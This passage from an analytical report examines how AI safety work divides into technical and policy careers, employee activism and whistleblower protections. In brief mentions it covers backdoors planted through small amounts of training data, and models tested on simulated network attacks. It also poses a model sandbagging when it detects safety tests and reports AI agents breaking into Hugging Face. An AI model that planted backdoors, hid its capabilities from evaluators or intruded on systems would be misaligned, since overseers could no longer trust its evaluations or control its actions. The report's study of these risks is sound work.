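Repeating all of the training would cost too much, so the inspector has to rely on samples. If training has 1,000 stretches and the company used forbidden data in 100 of them, an inspector who repeats 20 stretches at random has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 100. If the company used forbidden data in only one stretch, the chance is 2%. Testing the saved copies can help, but Reuel and colleagues report that this method can still miss small amounts of harmful data. A small amount may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes the model misbehave when it encounters a certain trigger.

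The method also doesn't work when the company can't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns partly from the results of its own actions. It requires the company to show the inspector its data, code and model, which the company may regard as trade secrets. An inspector without this access could try to infer from the model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. Proving that a company did not use certain data also needs better methods.

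Reuel and colleagues recommend this problem to specialists in machine learning theory and cryptography. A solution could make a good technical paper and help a regulator, so these specialists would not face the choice between the two that Andrew Abbott's theory of professional purity suggests. But a lawyer still has to decide how much evidence is enough and what happens to a company that fails the test. Reuel and colleagues also warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, and note that tools for monitoring AI developers could help governments spy on ordinary users.

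The political scientist Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives a more general reason for combining the two kinds of work. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, he argues that many safety improvements let a developer get more performance for the same risk. A company could use such an improvement to make its system safer or to build a more powerful system that is as dangerous as the old one. Technical research gives the company this choice, and competition and law influence which option it takes. In 2024 Trager's institute was planning to train doctoral students in computer science and engineering to work on technical AI governance.

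### Technical staff in government

The government institutes employ researchers to test models. A tester at Britain's AI Security Institute might build a simulated company network, give a model tools for attacking it and record how far the model gets. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack of this kind, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so later that month. The tester needs technical skill to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly built. She also has to explain to officials what success in a simulation implies for a real hospital or bank.

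Paul Christiano's career shows how closely government posts in AI safety are tied to technical research. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing project became the independent organization METR. Transformer describes him as head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government that hires people like him gets advisers whom company researchers respect, but it may also ask them to judge the work of former colleagues.

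Like the Council of Economic Advisers, AI safety institutes give experts a permanent place in government, but ministers can still change what the experts work on. When Britain renamed its institute, it also put more emphasis on crime and national security. A researcher who had joined to study bias in AI systems would have found less support for her work, even if other scientists rated it highly.

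| | Technical safety | Technical AI governance | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical employers | AI companies, non-profit laboratories, universities | Think tanks, universities, government institutes | Think tanks, legislatures, ministries |
| Evidence of ability | Experiments, code, papers | Tests and tools that officials can use | Clear memos, legal or policy training, government experience |
| Scarce resource | Models and computing power | Models, and officials who know what they need | Access to decision-makers |
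| Main judges | Other researchers | Researchers and officials | Officials and policy employers |

### MIRI leaves research for politics

For about a decade, MIRI worked on some of the most abstract questions in AI safety, such as how an agent should reason about mathematical claims it can't yet prove. In January 2024 its leaders announced that they would now prioritize policy and communications, followed by research. They thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to stop the development of AI systems more intelligent than people. Abbott had expected professionals to drift the other way, towards problems that only their colleagues care about.

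MIRI's leaders had concluded that their technical problem was too hard, and they expected that failing to solve it would kill everyone. That gave them a reason to turn to politics that most researchers never have. They also had less technical standing to lose than they once did, because by the early 2020s most donors and young researchers preferred experiments on real models to MIRI's kind of theory.

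MIRI could also change direction more easily than a professional society. Unlike the American Physical Society in 1969, it had no members to divide, only staff and donors who could leave if they disagreed. Its researchers on the theory of agents left in 2024, and it built up a technical governance team. MIRI thus moved into policy partly by changing who worked there, while some of its mathematicians continued doing mathematics elsewhere.

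### A community that includes both careers

Technical and policy staff in AI safety often have the same background. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how this community recruits members and produces knowledge. It studies four activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

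According to the paper, these activities reinforce one another. It describes an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums and takes a job at an AI company because she wants to reduce the risks. In her spare time, she reads safety papers on the same forums. Other members go into universities and policy organizations, so officials and company researchers may have learned about AI risk from the same books and friends.

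This helps technical and policy specialists work together, because a policy analyst who doesn't understand a test result probably knows someone who does. But it also makes their agreement less informative. If a laboratory researcher, a think tank and a congressional fellow all warn a senator about the same danger, she may think she has heard three independent opinions. In this respect the community resembles Peter Haas's epistemic communities.

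Ahmed says in the interview with Hendrix that she began the study in 2022, when FTX money was flowing into the field. She found that some recipients had little connection to the movement behind the money. Computer science professors, for example, used grants to take a semester off teaching and regarded them as ordinary research funding. The study focuses on AI safety and barely covers rival groups such as AI ethics researchers, so it can't show whether the AI safety community is unusually close-knit. Many academic fields also have their own forums, prizes and friendships.

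The shared identity may be weakening as the field grows. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an opinion article, laments that many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. One would expect this in a maturing profession, where people identify more with their work than with the movement that led them to it. The change could make AI safety more welcoming to outsiders, but it could also leave technical and policy staff with less in common, now that they train in different places and work for different employers.

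### Should a research conference speak on policy?

Machine learning researchers who never joined this community also have knowledge that governments need. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that they organize through NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He argues that the AI field has many ways to produce evidence and a few ways to summarize it, such as the International AI Safety Report, but no established way for scientists to work out what they agree on.

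His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments and organizations nominate the panel's authors, who try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms. Governments go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

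Bommasani suggests starting with a permanent working group, a one-year track for papers that help build consensus, and debates with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after the conference. He would begin with technical questions that are delaying policy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies with the most capable models to test them with "state of the art" methods, but researchers haven't agreed on which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether rules should apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger.

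Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is not the job of NeurIPS, and he replies that the conference already shapes scientific consensus through peer review, accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. This reply is only partly convincing, because an accepted paper states only its authors' position, while a statement of consensus would seem to speak for everyone who attends. American scientific societies avoided political positions in the 1960s for much the same reason. A survey or debate would avoid the problem because it can report disagreement without forcing anyone to leave or stay silent. A working group that announced conclusions would be riskier, particularly since NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this conflict of interest through rules like those it uses for reviewing papers.

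Some AI researchers expect machines to replace all human labour within a few years, while others expect AI to be a fairly normal technology. They may still agree on how to measure a model's abilities, or on what evidence would settle their dispute. Some people may object that AI researchers are too divided, but Bommasani answers that climate scientists once disagreed strongly too.

The second objection is more serious for AI safety than for climate science. Bommasani acknowledges that the climate panel's search for consensus has tended to favour expected outcomes over extreme ones, because scientists agree on expected outcomes more easily. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus process could therefore give officials sound advice on which tests to trust but little guidance on the catastrophes that many AI safety researchers most want to prevent.

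## Whether AI safety research is dividing into technical and policy work

AI safety now has separate technical and policy careers, so the field has some division of labour. It is less clear whether technical researchers have withdrawn from policy work or stopped collaborating with policy specialists. Researchers have counted the field's staff, co-authors and topics, but often to answer other questions.

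### How many people do each kind of work

A 2022 estimate put the field at about 300 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 100 in non-technical work, which includes governance, advocacy and forecasting. In September 2025, the same analyst estimated about 600 and 500. The non-technical share therefore rose from 25% to about 45%, which is hard to reconcile with a field turning away from policy.

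The rise in the non-technical share is probably smaller than it looks. The 2025 lists give each organization's founding year, and those that already existed in 2022 had about 400 technical and 300 non-technical FTE in 2025. If they had been the same size in 2022, the non-technical share would already have been about 42% that year. So nearly all of the rise comes from older organizations expanding much faster on the policy side, or from the second search finding policy organizations that the first missed.

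Some of the growth was real. On Google Scholar, 45 researchers used the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. Governments also created new posts. The European AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, none of which existed before 2023, had about 85 full-time-equivalent non-technical staff between them.

The figures for individual organizations are rough. The analyst found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on AI safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that it had about 18 technical FTE, not the 10 listed. He added that the lists missed many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside safety organizations. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed with 25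 non-technical FTE, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The non-technical list includes staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, and the technical list includes the non-profit Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40.

"Non-technical" also covers more than policy. Only about 300 of the 489 non-technical FTE on the 2025 list are at organizations the analyst classed under governance or advocacy. Most of the others do research or forecasting, some of it meant for officials. Small changes in the assumptions give very different shares.

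| Calculation | Share of all FTE |
|---|---|
| Non-technical staff in 2022, original estimate | 25% |
| Non-technical staff in 2022, if older organizations already had their 2025 size | about 42% |
| Non-technical staff in 2025, original estimate | about 45% |
| Non-technical staff in 2025, if there are really twice as many technical researchers | about 29% |
| Staff of governance and advocacy organizations only, 2025 | about 27% |

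Any of these shares would mean AI safety has a sizeable policy workforce, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that it is growing faster than the technical one.

### Whether technical researchers have withdrawn

The headcounts are sorted mainly by employer, so they miss any policy work that technical researchers do. If the 300 technical staff in 2022 each spent 10% of their time advising officials, and the 600 in 2025 each spent 2%, their contribution to policy work would have fallen from 30 FTE to 12. The field's total policy work, including that of policy staff, would still have risen from 130 FTE to 512, even though the typical technical researcher had largely withdrawn from policy.

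Nobody appears to have measured those hours. It is also hard to say what the field's early members did that their successors have given up. Today's government institutes did not yet exist, so early members could not have held posts there. They may have had more time to give informal advice when the field was small, but this is a guess.

### Who writes papers with whom

Separation should be easier to detect, because published papers show which researchers work together. However, the largest study of these collaborations compares AI safety with AI ethics, the study of present harms of AI such as bias and lack of accountability. Both fields include technical researchers and policy specialists, so the divide between them is a poor proxy for the divide between technical and policy work.

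Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified authors as safety or ethics authors if their papers matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed otherwise.

Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the share of collaborations that join two authors from the same group. It was 83.1% among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, which they call the starkest evidence of a schism. Yet 51% of these authors were mixed, which fits poorly with two closed groups. The overall figure is also higher than the rate for either group, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. It may include collaborations between two mixed authors, but the paper describes it as covering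 people who work exclusively on safety or ethics.

The classification itself also creates some of the separation, because under its definitions a pure safety author can never share a paper with a pure ethics author. If a safety specialist and an ethics specialist write a paper that matches keywords from both fields, both become mixed authors. If the paper matches only ethics keywords, the safety specialist becomes a mixed author.

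Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two null models, artificial networks that show what chance alone would produce. One keeps every collaboration in place but shuffles the authors' labels. The other keeps each author's number of collaborators but changes who those collaborators are. Homophily in the real network was significantly higher than in either model. But shuffling also breaks the link between a paper's keywords and its authors' labels, so this test can't show how much of the result comes from the classification.

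The same models make the study's other well-known finding less worrying. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, which suggests that contact between the fields depends on a few people.

| Share of shortest paths through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Changed collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
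| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

If authors were labeled at random, the top 1% would still lie on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors having very many collaborators, and it would appear with almost any way of dividing authors into two fields.

Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. That is about a fifth fewer, so the two groups are noticeably, but far from completely, separated.

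In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc attributes the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research to separate funders. Safety research relies heavily on a few technology fortunes, while universities, government agencies and progressive foundations fund AI ethics. Someone who wants to use interpretability to study racial bias may find that safety funders have no category for the topic and ethics funders can't judge the method. The post doesn't show that such proposals fail to get funding. If separate funders do cause the gap, technical and policy specialists within AI safety should be less divided than safety and ethics researchers, because Coefficient Giving has funded both technical and policy work on safety.

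### Similar problems and different methods

Two groups of researchers can study increasingly similar topics while rarely writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of laboratories and research groups. They used a computer to measure how similar the titles and abstracts were. One of them also read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy.

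The two literatures have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. The researchers warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. But the two fields do share concerns about misleading benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance, including a lack of standards and of coordination between countries.

AI ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold developers to account, while safety papers often focus more on keeping systems technically reliable. Ethics researchers also frequently involve the people a system affects, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers almost never do.

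The paper also describes "compartmentalized coexistence", a kind of cooperation in which groups attend the same conferences and divide the work neatly but never discuss how the parts fit together. This could easily turn into separation. Technical and policy specialists could end up working this way. An evaluator might report how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and a lawyer might draft a rule requiring "adequate" refusals, without either of them deciding what rate is adequate.

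### How often technical researchers work with others

The most direct evidence on the boundary between technical and policy work comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Thirty-two were mainly technical, 26 were sociotechnical (psychologists and other social scientists, for example), 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on philosophy or ethical theory. They rated how often they collaborated with each area on a scale from 1 to 5.

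Technical researchers collaborated across areas significantly less than governance or sociotechnical researchers, who did not differ significantly from each other. However, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area.

Technical researchers may be less interested in working with policy specialists than the reverse, but group sizes could explain part of the difference in collaboration rates. Suppose 600 technical researchers and 500 policy specialists have 300 joint projects, each with one person from each group. That averages 0.5 projects per technical researcher and 0.6 per policy specialist, even if both groups are equally willing to collaborate.

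The sample probably makes the field look better connected than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings these disciplines together. A technical researcher with no interest in policy has little reason to attend. They also ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether collaboration is declining.

The 17 interviews that accompanied the survey mostly covered studies with human participants, such as experiments on how people use AI. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in" more socially oriented questions while keeping the work looking like an ordinary AI doctorate. If other students do this, their theses will look more technical than their interests are.

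Survey respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle to studies with human participants, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, while concern about their careers averaged only 0.9. As with the surveys of climate scientists, though, lack of time may partly reflect which work advances their careers.

### What companies and universities study

Technical researchers can help officials they never meet by studying the right questions. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined whether researchers study what happens after people start using AI systems. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

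The companies' safety papers concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them, mostly before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Counting papers on all topics and not just safety, only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with risky real-world uses or effects of AI in areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

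Strauss and colleagues found the papers on risky uses by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. For medicine, the terms they list are hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so they could have missed a paper about doctors diagnosing patients. The data also end in March 2025, and according to Bo and colleagues, leading companies have only very recently begun to publish more on how people use their systems.

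Research done before a model's release can be highly relevant to policy. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model wants to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The neglected topics matter more to other officials, such as a health minister deciding how hospitals should use the model. The figures therefore suggest that research serves some parts of government better than others, but they are weak evidence that it neglects policy in general.

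Academics studied messy real-world topics slightly more than company researchers did. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Companies have detailed records of how people use their products, but publishing evidence of harm could lead to lawsuits. University researchers risk less by publishing such evidence, but they usually can't see the records. Andrew Abbott's idea of professional purity doesn't explain this difference well, because academics depend more on their peers' opinion and so should have avoided these topics at least as much as company researchers did.

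Co-authorship can overstate how separate two groups are. In the same study, company and university researchers wrote surprisingly few papers together, although people constantly moved between the two. Someone who leaves a university for a company takes her knowledge and friendships with her, but a list of joint papers would not show this.

### Whether AI safety is stuck in technical terms

Researchers can also work closely with governments and still describe every problem in the language of their own discipline. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes this complaint about the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published before an AI summit in Paris. The report discusses a wide range of risks, including job losses and environmental damage, but focuses on technical ways to reduce them.

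Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. Its central idea is that safety depends on the whole system, including operators, managers and laws, not on one component. For example, a hospital might use an AI model that is right 99 times out of 100 to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. If the nurses are too busy to question the model and nobody has the authority to overrule it, the hundredth patient may die. Another hospital could use a less accurate model more safely by having a nurse check every decision.

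A model can be reliable without being safe, and Dobbe thinks the field often confuses reliability with safety. He finds the confusion understandable, because computer scientists and software engineers dominate AI research and naturally use the tools they know. His explanation resembles Michael Desch's complaint that political scientists choose questions to suit their methods.

Dobbe credits the report with acknowledging that competition can push companies to neglect risks and that companies know much more about their systems than governments do. The report even recommends system safety approaches, though not in its executive summary, where busy officials would be most likely to see them.

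Technical researchers can reply that policy work depends on their results. The hospital can't decide how many nurses should check the model until someone has measured how often it is wrong and for which patients. The governance specialists whom Bo and colleagues interviewed complained of too little evidence. One of them, a manager at a non-profit, said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". But these interviewees often wanted evidence about people, which a technical test of a model can't supply by itself.

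Dobbe has a good answer to the technical researchers' reply in the very report he criticizes, which acknowledges that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. For example, a hospital that relied on a laboratory accuracy figure might employ too few nurses. It therefore matters when other experts join the work. If they arrive after the tests are finished, they can only interpret the numbers, whereas a nurse who helped design the tests could have told the researchers which mistakes matter.

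None of this is evidence that technical researchers are withdrawing from policy. Writing nearly 300 pages for governments is policy work, and many of the writers were technical researchers. Dobbe's criticism is about the kind of advice they gave.

### Moving between technical and policy careers

Job moves could keep technical and policy specialists in touch even if they rarely write papers together. Paul Christiano, for example, moved from technical research to a government institute. But no published study appears to show how many people from technical fellowships later take policy jobs, or how many policy fellows return to research. The proportion of alumni "still working in AI safety" would not answer the question, because it would include both people who had switched between technical and policy work and people who had not.

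The 2025 headcount gives a rough idea of how many technical and non-technical staff could meet each other at work. Five active employers appear on both lists: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the research group Epoch AI. Together they had about 17% of the technical FTE and 14% of the non-technical FTE. The true figures are higher because the lists leave out Anthropic's non-technical staff, but most people listed worked for organizations that did mainly one kind of work. Even at the same employer, a tester and a policy adviser may never speak.

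Much of the recent argument about AI safety careers concerns people who do neither technical nor policy research. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) criticizes the field's training for concentrating on researchers. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz (2026) argues that research and policy programmes now train thousands of people a year, while organizations can't find enough programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for an online event, research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract only a few.

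People who make this case often have a stake in it. BlueDot Impact trains people for the field, and Topaz's article announced a new residency for generalists. Some experienced professionals have replied that they would gladly do such work but can't get in without a technical background or the right contacts. If they are right, suitable people exist and employers are failing to recruit them. Counting qualified applicants can't settle this, because employers differ on what counts as qualified. A former hospital manager might qualify at one organization but not at another that requires experience in AI safety.

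Generalists often connect technical and policy specialists. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a model deliberately performs worse when it detects a safety test. The researchers can publish a paper and move on, but to change a regulation, someone has to explain the result to an official, find the responsible committee and get a lawyer to draft the wording. If this is nobody's job, technical and policy staff can drift apart even if neither group wants to.

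Professionalization may contribute to a shortage of generalists. According to Topaz, generalists have no route like the technical and policy fellowships, so capable people choose technical ones even when the work doesn't suit them. If so, the field is losing the people who could connect its specialists because it created professional careers for the specialists first.

### What a better study would do

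Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether the field is dividing, and no published study appears to have done this. They could start with everyone who applies to the main technical and policy fellowships in a single year, including those who are rejected. For the next ten years, participants would report their jobs and collaborators, and keep a diary for a few randomly chosen weeks each year. The diaries would record policy work that doesn't show up in publications or job titles, such as a phone call to an official.

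Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be particularly useful for comparison, because they probably resemble those who narrowly won one. Later differences between the two groups would therefore mostly be due to the fellowship. If the technical fellows did much less policy work than these applicants, the fellowship would have drawn them away from it. If both groups did equally little, the more likely cause would be their existing interests or the jobs available afterwards.

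A second group of applicants, starting five years later, would show whether newcomers did less policy work than the first group did at the same stage. The researchers would also need to ask participants whom they turned to for advice, and compare the answers with what chance would produce given the numbers of technical and policy researchers. Publication records alone could miss these ties, since a technical researcher who phones a policy analyst every week has not separated from policy, even if the two never publish together.

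Ten years is a long time to wait in AI, and the fellowships could give a partial answer much sooner by publishing anonymous job histories of their past participants. These would show how often people move between technical and policy work and whether they later return. They would not show how much time technical researchers spend talking to officials.

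## How employment at AI companies affects who speaks on policy

A researcher at an AI company may break her contract by phoning an official, whereas a university researcher loses only an hour she could have spent on a paper. Companies provide many of the technical jobs in AI safety, so their rules affect which experts legislators and the public hear from.

### What company researchers agree to

Most company researchers in the United States work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that isn't illegal. They have nothing like the written charges and hearing before colleagues that the American Association of University Professors proposed in 1915 for professors facing dismissal. They also sign confidentiality agreements, which can cover information a regulator would want, such as how a model behaved in an unpublished test.

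AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that become theirs, or "vest", over several years, which makes it expensive to leave early. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years. If she resigns in protest after one year, she gives up $3 million. A tenured economist who publishes criticism of the company gives up nothing comparable.

Companies also review papers before publication. In 2020 Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected and soon lost her job, although Google said she had resigned. Review can discourage people from publishing even when nobody blocks a particular paper. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, left in 2024 partly because the company reviewed its publications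 from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important.

An AI company has a policy team to speak for it, and a researcher who contradicts her employer's lobbyists may disrupt a negotiation. A university, by contrast, has no official view of most bills, so two of its professors can contradict each other at the same hearing without embarrassing it.

### Bargaining power and its early successes

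Companies still have to keep researchers they can't easily replace. Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers and attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to high demand for a limited supply of AI talent. An employer has to take a petition seriously even if only twenty people sign it, provided they know how to train its next model.

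The best-known success for employee protest came at Google in 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's policy but not the Pentagon's, since other contractors carried on with Maven. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

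Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics. They also asked objectors what they would do if their own organization took on military work they opposed, with options that included resigning. Because the question was hypothetical, the answers are a better guide to what researchers think is right than to what they would do if resigning meant losing unvested shares.

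Signatures can be hard to interpret too. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signers for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Many had not expected a pause to happen, and relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction. Many signed to get the public and governments to pay attention, without necessarily agreeing with the whole text.

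### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

The public learned in 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. The shares had already vested, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay he had earned. It backed down after press coverage.

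That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The group asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but that most of the dangers these employees feared were legal.

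Testifying before the Senate is more demanding than signing a statement, because a witness has to prepare evidence, answer senators' questions and stand by the answers on the public record. William Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, having left OpenAI earlier that year. Joining the government can require a greater sacrifice, because a civil service salary can't match a company's, and American conflict-of-interest law may require a new official to sell her shares or stay out of decisions that affect them.

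### What California's law protects

California went some way to meet the signers' demands with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers. Several conditions limit this protection:

- The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
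- She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's own rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- She must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

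Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because they can rarely see the messages in which managers discussed them.

The law mainly protects reporting to the authorities. It doesn't protect a researcher who posts her concerns online, gives an interview or takes her concerns to an independent testing organization. Much of what researchers did in 2026 therefore fell outside it. It also leaves out most of the people who train models, since assessing safety risks isn't their job.

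### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the first count of signatories, and Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" such research.

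The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Reporters sometimes missed this. Gold, for example, wrote in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and said they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now.

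Many of the signers were managers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't sign, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

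An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing in public with her chief executive. Signing took a few minutes and carried little obvious risk. Yet the GitHub user akrolsmir, who copied the list that day, counted 267 anonymous signers, or almost a quarter (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may have wanted to avoid strangers' abuse or a future employer's disapproval. Either way, many employees thought that a signature could harm them even when it did them no harm at their current company.

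The signers made the same request but held quite different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, was "not in favor of stopping". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. As with the 2023 letter, a signature is weak evidence of which policy the signer would choose.

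thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer important names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that it hid the stakes. An ordinary reader could take "emerging risks" to mean security failures like the Hugging Face attack, he argued, while a signer might mean the end of humanity. Both points can be right. The vague wording probably brought in more signers, but it also gave officials little idea of what those signers would support.

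### What share of researchers signed

Andrew Trask compared the number of signers on the evening of 28 July with each company's staff on LinkedIn, in figures that thezvi reproduces.

| Company | Signers | All staff on LinkedIn | Share | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Endorsed it; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Endorsed it; chief executive did not sign |
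| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | General statement about safety |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | |

The share was highest at the company that supported the letter most strongly, which would fit with an employer's approval making it easier to sign. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-minded company, so it probably hired more people who already agreed with the letter. The figure for Google is also doubtful because its signers included people outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud.

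These are shares of all staff, and they can't be turned into a reliable share of research staff. The signers include recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer. Many signers gave no job, and "member of technical staff", the most common title, can mean a researcher or someone who maintains a mobile app. Calculating the share would also require the companies to say how many researchers they employ.

The estimated share of Anthropic's researchers who signed varies widely with the assumptions. If 60% of its 546 signers were researchers and it employed 1,000 researchers, about 33% of them signed. If 40% of the signers were researchers and it employed 2,500, about 9% did. Losing a third of its researchers could threaten a company's next model, but it might be able to replace 9%. The list alone doesn't show which estimate is closer, though it shows support among the most senior scientists.

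### Resigning in public, or staying and agreeing

Jacob Coxon, who signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic only that summer. He went well beyond the letter, writing in a thread on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he also thought that slowing down might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

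AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Sceptics often dismiss companies' warnings about AI as a way to advertise how powerful their products are. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt, and he was more believable than a chief executive because he had just given up a job in the industry. The experiments on scientists' credibility didn't test employees who criticize their own employer's product, so they are little help here.

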